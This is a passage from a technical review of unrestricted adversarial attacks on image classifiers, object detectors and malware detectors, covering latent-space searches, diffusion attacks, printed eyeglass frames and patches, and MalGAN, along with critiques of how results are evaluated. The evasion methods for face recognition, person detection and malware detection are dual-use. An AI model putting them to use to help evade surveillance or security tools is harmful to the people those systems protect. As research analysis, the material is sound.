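Song and colleagues attacked two certified defences for MNIST, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong, and three classifiers with PGD-based adversarial training. For each certified defence, they made 1,000 untargeted images of each digit. For the other classifiers, they made 100 images for each pair of source and target classes.

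| Target model | Data | Success, no added noise | Success, added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, Raghunathan and colleagues | MNIST | 86.6% | – |
| Certified, Kolter and Wong | MNIST | 88.8% | – |
| Adversarially trained | MNIST | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| Adversarially trained | SVHN | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| Adversarially trained | CelebA | 91.1% | 86.7% |

These averages combine very different results for different digits. Against the defence by Raghunathan and colleagues, workers agreed with the intended label for 96.8% of the 8s but only 48.3% of the 1s. Against Kolter and Wong's, the figures were 96.3% and 57.3%. A 1 is usually a single stroke, so there may be few ways to change it that fool a classifier and still leave a 1. About half of the supposed adversarial 1s were therefore not valid adversarial examples, and an attacker without human labellers couldn't tell which.

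These results don't contradict the proofs behind the certified defences, because the proofs only cover images close to a known one, and the generated digits don't have to be. The proofs guarantee that perturbations of size 0.1 can succeed on at most 35.0% of images against the defence by Raghunathan and colleagues, and at most 5.8% against Kolter and Wong's. The 5.8% also isn't directly comparable with the 88.8%, because it is a share of given images that an attacker might be able to alter successfully, whereas the 88.8% is a share of images that the attacker has already selected for fooling the classifier.

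The same caution applies to adversarial training. PGD fooled the adversarially trained classifiers 10.4% of the time on MNIST, 59.9% on SVHN and 20.5% on CelebA, but it had to start from given images and could change them only within a small bound. Song and colleagues don't report how many searches failed before each success, so adversarial training may have slowed their attack without affecting the reported success rates.

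Later work supports the view that adversarial training does little to stop latent searches. In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) tested five classifiers on each of three image tasks, using a gradient-based search to measure how far a latent vector has to move before the prediction changes. The classifiers hardest to fool this way were the most accurate on clean images, as Zhao and colleagues had found, and not the most robust to norm-bounded perturbations. Conventional robustness did, however, make the smallest successful latent changes more visible in the resulting images.

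### Could people spot the generated images?

An attacker could also beat a certified defence by using PGD with a larger perturbation than the proof covers. Song and colleagues raised the PGD limit until its success rate was close to that of their own attack. This took a limit of 0.31 against the defence by Raghunathan and colleagues and 0.2 against Kolter and Wong's. They then showed workers an adversarial image next to an unmodified one from the dataset and asked which was synthetic. Workers who guessed would be right about 50% of the time.

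Against the first of these defences, workers picked out the PGD images 92.9% of the time and the generated images 76.8% of the time. Against Kolter and Wong's, the figures were 87.6% and 78.2%. The generated images were harder to spot, but the test doesn't show how much of the workers' success with them was due to the attack, because it didn't include ordinary images from the same generator. Workers may have just noticed flaws in the digits generated by a 2018 GAN.

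### Limited transfer

Song and colleagues also tested other classifiers on the worker-confirmed MNIST images that had fooled the adversarially trained network. The table shows each classifier's accuracy.

| Classifier | Clean images | Generated, no added noise | Generated, added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
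| ResNet, adversarially trained | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Certified, Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Certified, Kolter and Wong | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

Without added noise, the three uncertified networks still labelled more than 92% of the images correctly. Most of the images relied on mistakes specific to one network, so they would be little help to a black-box attacker who couldn't query the target.

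Adding noise increased transfer to four of the five classifiers. However, noise of up to 0.3 per pixel is a full-strength perturbation attack on MNIST, and such perturbations already transfer well between undefended networks, so the latent search may have contributed little to the improvement.

### Larger images with StyleGAN2

Generating convincing photographs takes a better GAN than generating digits. StyleGAN2, which can produce realistic faces at 1024 × 1024, made it possible to apply latent search to face recognition. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) describes Latent-HSJA, an attack in which the attacker sees only the classifier's top label. The attacker tries to make a face that looks like one person, the source, but that the classifier identifies as another, the target.

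An existing encoder network converts photographs of both people into StyleGAN2 latent vectors, $w_{\text{src}}$ and $w_{\text{trg}}$. The search starts at $w_{\text{trg}}$, where the classifier already gives the target's name, and moves towards $w_{\text{src}}$:

$$\min_{w} \|w_{\text{src}} - w\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(G(w)) = y_{\text{trg}}.$$

This attack adapts its steps from HopSkipJump, which normally works on pixels. HopSkipJump finds the boundary between two labels by repeatedly halving the gap between two points, one on each side. It then tests random points near the boundary to estimate which direction leads away from it, takes a step in that direction, and repeats the process. The label stays on the target throughout, so the attack success rate is always 100%. The attacker uses the queries to make the face look more like the source.

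Na and colleagues tested this method on a classifier that recognised 307 people. They compared the method with the pixel version using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look (lower is better).

| Queries | HopSkipJump on pixels | Latent-HSJA |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.287 | 0.119 |
| 5,000 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| 20,000 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

The latent search is much better with few queries. Stopping the pixel search early leaves visible noise over the face, while every step of the latent search gives a clean face. With 20,000 queries, however, the pixel search gets closer to the source.

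The comparison slightly favours Latent-HSJA. Na and colleagues measured how far its images were from StyleGAN2's reconstruction of the source photograph, so any errors in the reconstruction didn't count. For the pixel search, they measured the distance from the photograph itself.

They also attacked Clarifai's commercial celebrity recognition service, with the company's permission. The service recognised more than 10,000 people and charged a tenth of a cent per query, so an attack of about 20,000 queries cost roughly $20. The average LPIPS over five pairs of celebrities was 0.125, noticeably worse than on their own classifier.

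The identity of a generated face is harder to determine than the class of a digit. A face generated partway between two people doesn't depict a real person, and Na and colleagues had no human judges to say whom it resembled. They acknowledge that some results were unconvincing even when the latent distance was small. In another experiment, they generated 80,000 random faces, which the classifier collectively matched to at least 305 of its 307 people. They rightly don't count these faces as adversarial examples, since a face that the classifier identifies as a celebrity may really look like that celebrity.

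### Logos that a detector takes for traffic signs

An attacker can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing a generator that never produces the target class. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) searched an off-the-shelf GAN that makes company logos for ones that an object detector, which finds and labels objects in a scene, would report as traffic signs. A logo on a van or a billboard would hardly attract attention. The generator doesn't need to take a class label, because the detector's correct output is always that there is no sign.

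The search combines an attack term with one that keeps the latent vector typical of those used to train the GAN. Those vectors had entries drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The second term computes the mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of the current vector's entries and penalises the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \log \frac{1}{\hat\sigma} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2 + \hat\mu^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

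This is zero when $\hat\mu = 0$ and $\hat\sigma = 1$. Without it, the search reached regions that the generator's training had not covered, and the logos looked artificial. It is a looser restriction than Song and colleagues used, since it controls only the overall mean and spread, not individual entries.

Within 2,000 steps, the search succeeded 67% of the time against the detector Faster R-CNN built on ResNet-101, and 76% of the time against the version built on Inception v2. It succeeded only 5% of the time against SSD MobileNet, a faster but less accurate detector, but an attacker can keep trying and would need about 20 attempts for each successful logo. Between 17% and 64% of the logos made against one detector also fooled another.

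Kotuliak and colleagues then printed nine logos, each 20 cm wide, on ordinary paper and photographed each from six positions. The Inception detector detected a sign in all 18 photographs of the three logos made to fool it, and the ResNet detector did so in 16 of the 18 photographs of its three. Neither detector found a sign in the two ordinary logos printed for comparison. The attack therefore still works after printing and from different angles, at least in this small test.

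They also claim that people can't distinguish the adversarial logos from the GAN's other output, but they didn't run a study to check. A study would have been useful because the search might well favour round logos with red borders, which some people might take for signs too.

### What diffusion models change

Most recent attacks of this kind use diffusion models instead of GANs. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) attributes the change to better image quality. Diffusion models are also easier to train and less likely to lose the variety of the data.

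A diffusion model is trained on real images with varying amounts of random noise added, and it learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over hundreds of steps.

A GAN turns a latent vector into an image in one pass, so the attacker can only choose the vector. A diffusion model produces a partly finished image after every step. The attacker can push each one slightly towards the wrong label, and the remaining steps tend to smooth away whatever looks unnatural. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two common ways to do this: mixing PGD perturbations into the process, or using a classifier's gradient to guide the denoising. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses the technique for protection, altering photographs to make it harder for AI models to work out where they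 were taken.

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, use gradient guidance. At each step, the diffusion model first produces a slightly cleaner image $\bar x_{t-1}$, guided by the true class. The attack then adds

$$\sigma_t^2\, s_a\, \nabla \log p_f(y_{\text{target}} \mid \bar x_{t-1}),$$

where $p_f$ is the target model's probability for the wrong label, $\sigma_t$ is the noise level at that step and $s_a$ sets the strength. The true class plays the same part here as in the generator of Song and colleagues, and the gradient replaces their attack term. When the image is finished, the attack adds noise to it again, adjusts this noise to favour the wrong label, and uses it as the next starting point. With 1,000 denoising steps and three rounds, one image can take 3,000 steps.

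Huang and Tang compared ScoreAdv with other attacks on ImageNet. ScoreAdv's images made against ResNet-50 fooled that network 97.6% of the time and nine others 51.2% of the time on average. AdvDiff, an earlier diffusion attack, averaged 49.7% on the same nine networks, and PGD averaged 23.8%. ScoreAdv's lead over AdvDiff on other networks was larger when the images were made against VGG-19, at 50.9% to 43.7%. ScoreAdv's Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of images have more similar statistics, was 44.9, compared with 45.4 for the next-best attack and 72.7 for PGD. Purifying the images with a diffusion model, a defence against such attacks, lowered ScoreAdv's success rate by 19 points and PGD's by 51.

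Diffusion attacks thus look clearly better than PGD when no norm bound applies, but the differences among the diffusion attacks are often small. The comparison included no GAN-based attack. All the measures were automatic, which matters because the guidance pushes the image towards the wrong class. Huang and Tang describe the aim of each push as a sample that "embodies the semantic information of the target class". If enough of that information ends up in the image, people may agree with the classifier's new label.

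*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related conflict between fooling the classifier and preserving the image. An attack designed to do both at once may sacrifice image quality for a higher success rate. The paper's method, APA, is meant to balance the two aims while improving transfer to unseen classifiers.

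Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, query the target model instead of relying on transfer. They start from a real image, run the diffusion process backwards to get a noisy version, and then denoise it. After each step, they make small trial changes, see how these affect the target model's probabilities, and keep the changes that help. With 720 queries per image, this reduced the average accuracy of 11 classifiers to 12.1%, with an FID of 59.6. The best transfer attack, a version of APA, made no queries and reduced the average accuracy to 17.7%, with an FID of 72.0.

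Chen and colleagues also report that their attack beat Latent-HSJA on ResNet-50, even when Latent-HSJA had ten times as many queries. This result shows little about whether diffusion models are better than GANs for such attacks, because they had rebuilt Latent-HSJA to search a diffusion model's latent vectors instead of StyleGAN2's. Latent-HSJA also uses only the classifier's top label, while their attack uses the classifier's probabilities, which contain much more information per query.

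They tried two ways of making the denoising itself contribute to the attack. One guides it towards the label that the target model ranks second. This lowered accuracy by another 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the query method, but it could add features of the competing class to the image. The other slightly changes the text prompt's numerical representation, staying close to the original class. With 60 queries per step for the main attack, it lowered accuracy by 6 to 25 points and raised the FID by no more than 0.7. A stable FID suggests that image quality held up, but it doesn't show that the labels are still correct, since turning a photograph of one breed of dog into an equally good photograph of another would hardly affect it.

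## Generated patches, eyeglass frames and malware features

Some attackers can change only part of an input, but can change that part as much as they like. For example, someone trying to fool a face recogniser can't adjust every pixel the camera records, but can wear glasses with boldly patterned frames. Attackers face a different restriction with malware detectors, many of which check a list of the system functions a program uses. Removing a function may break the program, so the attacker only adds to the list.

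### Masks and eyeglass frames

A mask $M$ is a grid the size of the image, with a 1 wherever the attacker may change a pixel and a 0 everywhere else. If $x$ is the original image and $p$ is the new content, the attacked image is

$$x_A = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot p,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the grids pixel by pixel. Inside the mask the new content replaces the original completely, and outside it nothing changes.

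In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognisers by using a glasses-shaped mask and adjusting the pixels inside it by gradient descent, an attack that Wiyatno and colleagues describe in their review. The resulting frames didn't look much like those sold in shops. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues used a GAN to make the frames look more realistic. They collected pictures of real glasses, transferred the colours and textures onto one fixed frame shape, and trained a generator to turn 25 random numbers into a frame pattern, with a discriminator that compared its patterns with the real designs.

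The attack continues this training with a second aim:

$$\min_G \; \sum_z \log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big) - \lambda \sum_z L_F(x_A).$$

The first term is the ordinary GAN loss, and $L_F$ measures how well the frames fool the recogniser. For a wearer who wants to pass as person $t$,

$$L_F = F_t(x_A) - \sum_{i \ne t} F_i(x_A),$$

where $F_i$ is the probability that the recogniser gives to person $i$. The probabilities add up to 1, so this equals $2F_t - 1$ and rises as the recogniser becomes surer that the wearer is $t$. For dodging, where any wrong name will do, the loss instead rises as the probability of the wearer's own name falls.

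Unlike a latent search, this attack changes the generator's parameters, which can make its designs less realistic. Sharif and colleagues therefore stopped training as soon as the attack succeeded, or after one pass through the data at most, because longer runs produced conspicuous patterns.

When projected gradient descent (PGD) could alter only the frames, by at most 0.12 per pixel, it avoided recognition in 37% to 85% of digital tests, depending on the recogniser, and impersonated a chosen person in at most 13%. The GAN-generated frames avoided recognition in 100% of tests and impersonated the chosen person in at least 88%. Glasses cover so little of the face that small changes to them usually aren't enough, so the attacker has to make a visible pattern look ordinary.

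### Wearing the frames

Three of the researchers printed the patterns on glossy paper, stuck them to 3D-printed frames, and wore the frames in front of a camera. They stood at a fixed distance and moved their heads. They tested the frames against four face recognisers, each trained to identify either 10 or 143 people. The table shows the share of video frames that fooled the recogniser, averaged over the 12 combinations of wearer and recogniser.

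| Aim | GAN frames | Range | 2016 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging | 97% | 81–100% | 67% |
| Impersonation | 68% | 3–100% | 31% |

The dodging result is strong because the recognisers' training data included generated glasses, and non-adversarial frames caused misidentification only 3% to 22% of the time in digital tests.

The average overstates how well impersonation worked. When a target didn't work, the researchers picked another at random, and needed 22 targets to get the 12 results. Counting the ten abandoned targets as complete failures would lower the average to about 37%. A cautious system would also reject uncertain matches. With the confidence thresholds that Sharif and colleagues had set, four of the 12 impersonations didn't succeed in any video frame.

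Many of the impersonations failed because a printer can't reproduce some of the extreme colours in the patterns. The researchers had tried to prevent this by photographing a printed chart of all 16.7 million RGB colours and limiting the training designs to colours the printer could produce. Even so, the odds of success were about two thirds lower for the least printable patterns than for the most printable.

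Simulating lighting during training made the attacks less sensitive to it. Success rates averaged 96% for dodging and 61% for impersonation in light ranging roughly from that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop. Without the simulation, one wearer's dodging success rate fell from 88% to 40%.

The effect of viewing angle depended on the recogniser. For the two built on the VGG network, turning or nodding the head by ten degrees roughly halved the odds of success. For the two built on OpenFace, a ten-degree nod tripled the odds, but each degree of sideways tilt cut them by almost half. The wearers' heads moved through only about 13 degrees vertically and 17 horizontally, and the viewing distance never changed, so these results don't extend to faces in profile or to other distances.

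In an online study, 301 participants judged whether frame patterns were real or made by an algorithm. They called the real designs real 61% of the time, the GAN designs 47%, and the 2016 designs between 30% and 34%. Capping the size of the colour changes in the 2016 attack (a norm bound) didn't make its frames look any more real, so a cap couldn't have replaced the GAN here. Participants saw only flat pictures of the frames, so the study doesn't show whether a guard would notice them on a person.

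In a separate experiment, Sharif and colleagues trained generators on many people at once to make glasses that don't depend on the attacker's face. Ten pairs let at least 92% of the people left out of training dodge recognition in digital images. This figure is probably optimistic, since the researchers chose the ten pairs by how well they worked on the test images. Wiyatno and colleagues describe the GAN version in general as making glasses that don't depend on the attacker's face, but that is true only of this experiment.

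### A dog on a T-shirt

A patch can also hide a person from an object detector. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, left the generator's parameters alone and searched the latent vectors of BigGAN, a pretrained GAN that they asked for pictures of dogs. Each step pastes the generated dog onto the clothes of people in photographs and adjusts the latent vector $z$ to lower

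$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \big[ P_{\text{obj}}^{\,j}(x_i)\, P_{\text{person}}^{\,j}(x_i) \big] + 0.1\, L_{\text{TV}}(G(z)).$$

The detector estimates two probabilities for each box $j$ it draws in photograph $x_i$: that the box contains an object, and that the object is a person. Minimising the loss lowers the product of these probabilities for the most confident box in each photograph. $L_{\text{TV}}$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth pictures over speckled ones.

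To keep the dog realistic, Hu and colleagues clip every entry of $z$ to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, with $\tau$ normally set to 50. This limit is very loose, because BigGAN's training draws the entries from a standard normal distribution, where a value beyond 5 almost never occurs. The search can therefore go far outside the range the generator was trained on. A smaller $\tau$ gave patches that looked more natural but fooled the detector less.

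The next table shows average precision in the digital test, scaled so that the same detector scores 100% when nobody wears a patch. A lower score means a stronger attack. Hu and colleagues made the dog patch to attack YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast detector, and compared it with a 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues that doesn't have to look natural.

| Patch | YOLOv4-tiny | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
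| Plain white | 59.7% | 65.4% |
| Plain grey | 64.7% | 61.5% |
| GAN dog | 8.7% | 60.0% |
| Thys and colleagues | 3.3% | 39.4% |

The dog patch is nearly as effective as the unnatural patch against the detector it was made for. But it does barely better than a grey square against Faster R-CNN, so it is a poor choice when the detector is unknown.

In the physical test, one person wore a T-shirt printed with the dog patch, at 30 × 40 cm, and stood about two metres from the camera beside someone in an ordinary shirt. The detector always found the person in the ordinary shirt. It found the person wearing the patch 24% of the time in a laboratory and a living room, 38% in a hallway, and 43% to 44% on a balcony and on grass. A shirt with an ordinary picture of a dog would have been a better control, because even plain patches lowered the score in the digital test.

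Turning the body weakens the patch's effect, particularly outdoors. *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) describes further tests in which the detector found a front-facing wearer 51% of the time outdoors and a turning one 82% of the time. Indoors the figures were 39% and 48%. Small steps made little difference in either place.

These tests provide little evidence about the effect of distance, since nobody moved more than a step. In the digital tests, patches were much less effective when they were smaller relative to the person. Average precision was 1.6% when the patch size was 30% of the person's bounding box, 17.3% at 20%, and 74.6% at 10%. Walking away from the camera doesn't change this ratio, but the camera records the pattern in fewer pixels, so a patch that depends on fine detail could fail.

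Training on distorted patches helped very little. Under a combination of rotation, shifting, creasing, blur and partial covering, a patch trained on those distortions left the detector's average precision at 60.4%, compared with 63.4% for one trained without them. Hu and colleagues suspect that the GAN's latent space is too limited to contain a patch that withstands all these distortions. In *DAP*, Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of GAN patches in general.

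Later methods have changed both the search and the generator. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) replaces the detector's gradient with an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the latent vector and moves towards the ones that work. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, as most whole-image attacks have done. It reports more natural patches with competitive attack performance, so the gain seems to be mainly in appearance. Hu and colleagues tested detectors from 2021 or earlier, so their success rates may not apply to current detectors.

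### Patches that show what a classifier has learned

A patch that people can describe may also help them find a classifier's mistakes. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet by changing the numbers inside BigGAN's intermediate layers. Their most successful version generates a square patch covering one sixteenth of the image. The attack looks for a change $\delta$ that minimises

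$$\mathbb{E}_{x, t, l}\Big[ H\big(f(x_A),\, y_{\text{target}}\big) + L_{\text{reg}}(x_A) \Big],$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy and $x_A$ is photograph $x$ with the patch at a random location $l$, after a random transformation $t$. Averaging over all three forces the search to find one patch that works on many photographs and in many positions.

Casper and colleagues wanted each patch to look like something, but not like the target class. Writing $p$ for the patch, they used

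$$L_{\text{reg}} = \lambda_1 L_{\text{TV}} + \lambda_2 L_D(p) + \lambda_3 S(c(p)) - \lambda_4 H\big(c(p),\, y_{\text{target}}\big).$$

$L_D$ is high when BigGAN's discriminator classifies the patch as fake. $S$ is the entropy of a second classifier $c$'s output, which is low when $c$ confidently classifies the patch as some object. The last term favours patches that $c$ does not classify as the target. Without it, an attack meant to get a bee labelled as a fly could generate a picture of a fly, which would reveal nothing about the network.

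Pasting in a real picture of the target class is a surprisingly weak attack. It gave the target an average confidence of only 0.24%, so the generated patches must do something other than depict the target object.

For the physical test, the researchers generated 100 disguised patches, printed the ten that worked best digitally, and photographed each one beside nine everyday objects, including a banana and a toaster. The network's average confidence in the target class was 31%, more than half the digital figure. The standard deviation was 32 percentage points, so some combinations worked very well and others hardly at all. An average patch would probably do worse, since these were the best ten of 100. The researchers don't report how success varied with distance or angle.

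The researchers also used the patches to devise attacks that need no generator. Patches that made the network classify bees as flies contained coloured balls, so the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network's classification changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence. This is good evidence that the coloured circles fooled the network, rather than some hidden pattern in the patch. It doesn't show how common such weaknesses are, because the researchers tried up to ten natural objects for most of these attacks and displayed the six best results out of 50 photographs.

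Casper and colleagues found that patches optimised pixel by pixel were the least effective of the seven kinds they compared, whereas Hu and colleagues think that a natural appearance inevitably weakens an attack. These findings may be compatible, because Casper and colleagues kept only patches that the network did not label as the target class, which may well have removed the strongest pixel patches. An attacker who doesn't care what the patch looks like has no reason to apply this filter.

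### MalGAN and malware features

MalGAN attacks classifiers that separate malware from harmless software. In *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, Hu and Tan (2017) represented each program by 160 numbers. Each number corresponds to one system function and is 1 if the program uses that function and 0 if it doesn't.

The generator takes a malware vector $m$ and ten random numbers, and returns a vector $o$ with entries between 0 and 1. Rounding these gives a binary vector $o'$, and the attacked vector is

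$$m' = m \lor o',$$

where $\lor$ means "or". If the original is (1, 0, 0, 1) and the generator returns (0, 1, 0, 0), the result is (1, 1, 0, 1). The generator can't turn a 1 into a 0. Hu and Tan imposed this rule because removing a function, such as the one that writes files, could stop the malware from working.

They assumed that the attacker knows which features the detector uses and can see its verdicts, but knows nothing else about it. A second network, the substitute detector, therefore learns to copy the detector's verdicts on harmless programs and on the generator's latest output, much as in AdvGAN's dynamic distillation. Rounding has no useful gradient, so during training the substitute receives the unrounded $\max(m, o)$. Where $m$ is already 1, this maximum is 1 whatever the generator does, so only the missing features pass a gradient back. The generator uses this gradient to learn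 which missing features lower the substitute's estimate that the program is malicious.

MalGAN is only loosely a GAN, since neither network checks whether the output resembles a real program. The loss also doesn't penalize the number of features added, so the generator could in principle switch on all 160.

Hu and Tan used 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware, and tested six detectors. The table shows the share of test malware that each detector caught when the attacker and the detector had trained on different programs.

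| Detector | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| Logistic regression | 91.8% | 0.01% |
| Decision tree | 92.0% | 2.1% |
| Support vector machine | 92.8% | 0% |
| Neural network | 94.4% | 0% |
| Vote of all five | 94.5% | 0% |

When the attacker and the detector trained on the same programs, no detector caught more than 0.2% of the altered malware. Against an older method that adds one feature at a time, guided by the gradient of a substitute detector, the random forest still caught about 91% of the test malware.

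Retraining the random forest on MalGAN's output raised its detection of those examples to 100%. Hu and Tan then retrained MalGAN against the new detector, and detection fell back to 0%. They repeated the cycle ten times with the same result, and concluded that detectors of this kind can hardly work. That conclusion is too strong, because they don't report how many harmless programs the retrained detector flagged as malware, and their setup always lets the attacker retrain last and query the detector as often as it needs.

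*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) also casts doubt on MalGAN's reliability. It describes a reconstruction of MalGAN in which the detector classified every adversarial example correctly, and proposes trying more stable ways of training GANs. A single failed reconstruction could have many causes, but it suggests that MalGAN's near-zero detection rates depend on the set-up.

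### Is there a program behind the vector?

Hu and Tan changed the lists of numbers, or vectors, that represent programs, but never built or ran a modified program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain why this matters. A detector computes a vector from a program, but this computation generally can't be reversed. Many programs may share one vector, and some vectors may belong to no program. With an image classifier that reads pixels directly, the attacked vector is already the attacked image. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey, makes the same distinction for Windows programs.

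According to Pierazzi and colleagues, an attack on real software has to specify which changes the attacker can make, which behaviour must survive them, how the program will stay plausible to a human analyst, and which automatic clean-up steps the changes must withstand. MalGAN's rule against removing features partly addresses the first two requirements but not the others. For example, a tool that strips unused code might remove an added function that the program never calls.

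Adding one feature to a real program may also add others that the attacker didn't want, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. MalGAN treats all 160 entries in its feature vector as independent, so an attacker may be unable to modify the program to match a vector that fools the detector, even if each addition is possible on its own.

The best reply to this objection is in the same paper, in which Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that produces complete Android apps and tested it using a collection of about 170,000 apps. The attack evaded both DREBIN, a well-known malware classifier, and a version of it hardened against such attacks, and took a few minutes per app on average. Detectors are therefore not safe just because vectors differ from programs, but this difference does mean that MalGAN's detection rates can't be taken as rates for working malware, which might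 be much easier to catch.

### What each constraint preserves

A norm bound, a mask and an add-only rule are all meant to keep the true label fixed while the classifier's output changes. A norm bound keeps the whole input close to the original, a mask leaves everything outside a chosen region (such as a pair of eyeglass frames) unchanged, and an add-only rule keeps a malware sample's existing features so that the program should still work.

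| Constraint | Permitted change | Meant to preserve | Left unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound | Small changes anywhere in the image | The image's overall appearance | Location of the changes |
| Mask | Any change inside one region | The visible remainder of the face or object | Colours and shapes inside the region |
| Add-only rule | Any feature the program lacks | What the program does | Number of added features |

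Generated patches and eyeglass frames both rely on human perception. A colleague would still recognise Sharif in strange glasses because the mask, which limits where the image can change, leaves most of his face unaltered. This works only while the masked region is small or unimportant. A mask covering the whole face would let an attacker substitute a photograph of someone else, and a wrong name could then hardly be called an error. The GAN serves a different purpose, which is to avoid arousing suspicion, and a patch can fail at that even if people still recognise the wearer.

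A program is classed as malware because of what it does when it runs, so it could look entirely different to an analyst and keep its label. This gives the attacker far more freedom than a norm bound would, and Pierazzi and colleagues therefore regard the size of the change to the feature vector as less relevant for real programs. But the add-only rule is the hardest of the three to verify. A computer can check from the image alone that a perturbation stays within its bound or its mask, and it can check just as easily that no entry in a malware vector has gone from 1 to 0. But to find out whether the malware still works, somebody has to build the program and test it.

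## What a small perturbation and a realistic image each guarantee

An attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the image, so judging success requires the correct label. AdvGAN uses the label of the original image. If that image shows a 3 and the perturbation is small, the attacked image presumably still shows a 3. A latent search that creates a new image has no original, so the attacker assumes that a generator given the label 3 has produced an image of a 3. Both assumptions can fail, and the attacker may then count a correct classification as an error.

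### What the bound makes possible

A norm bound lets a computer score an attack. The organisers of the MNIST challenge could compare the network's answers with the original labels without looking at the attacked images. Song and colleagues had no such bound, so their tests of two certified defences alone took about 100,000 judgements by human labellers.

Automatic scoring makes attacks easy to compare because everyone can use the same images, labels and perturbation limit. Adversarial training relies even more heavily on the assumption that a small perturbation doesn't change the correct label, because every attacked image keeps the original image's label. Certified defences also need a measurable substitute for human judgement, because nobody can write a proof about how people would label an image.

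Researchers rarely test whether the original label still applies to the adversarial image. In AdvGAN's human study, for example, workers chose which image looked more realistic but were not asked what it showed.

### Small changes that alter the true label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the assumption by looking for the opposite kind of failure. An invariance adversarial example changes the true label while the classifier's answer stays the same:

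$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad o(x^*) \ne o(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $o$ is the label people would give, and $x^*$ must still show a recognisable class. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned an image of a 3 into a 5, but classifiers that were too robust still labelled it a 3.

The attack doesn't use a classifier. To alter an 8, it slightly shifts and rotates training digits of other classes and picks the one that comes closest to the 8, perhaps a 3. The version that limits the number of changed pixels then groups the differences between the two digits into clusters and copies only the clusters needed to make the 8 look like a 3. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. Tramèr and colleagues counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new label.

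| Permitted change | Automated attack | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount (about 25 in successful cases) | 55% | – |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

With a limit of 0.4, someone can brighten a black pixel to 0.4 and darken a white one to 0.6, which removes four fifths of the contrast between a stroke and its background. Part of an 8 can almost disappear while the rest stays bright. One researcher made the digits by hand in an image editor, starting from 50 random test images, so this didn't require unusually favourable digits.

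Zhang and colleagues' certified defence is a classifier proved to give the correct test label for 87% of MNIST test digits under any perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated perturbations of that size, its answer matched the original label 96% of the time but people's new labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made digits, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is correct and the classifier behaved as proved, but it kept its answer even when people could see changes that should have altered it.

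Networks with other defences had the same problem. On digits whose true label had changed under the 0.3 limit, an undefended network matched the human label 33% of the time and a PGD-trained network never did. These figures come from a few dozen digits at most, but in a separate test by Tramèr and colleagues, networks trained against larger perturbations were less accurate on such digits.

A classifier can ignore such changes and still do well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain that MNIST digits are so uniform that features people would never use can predict the label. For instance, the number of bright pixels is fairly good evidence for an 8, and a change of 0.4 per pixel hardly affects it. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

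A more careful choice of ε would help, but no single value can solve the problem. Define

$$\epsilon^*(x) = \text{the size of the smallest perturbation that gives } x \text{ a different true class}.$$

A classifier that is robust only below $\epsilon^*(x)$ may still fail on larger changes that people would ignore. One that is robust beyond $\epsilon^*(x)$ must misclassify the image at that distance. To avoid both failures, a distance measure would have to put every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

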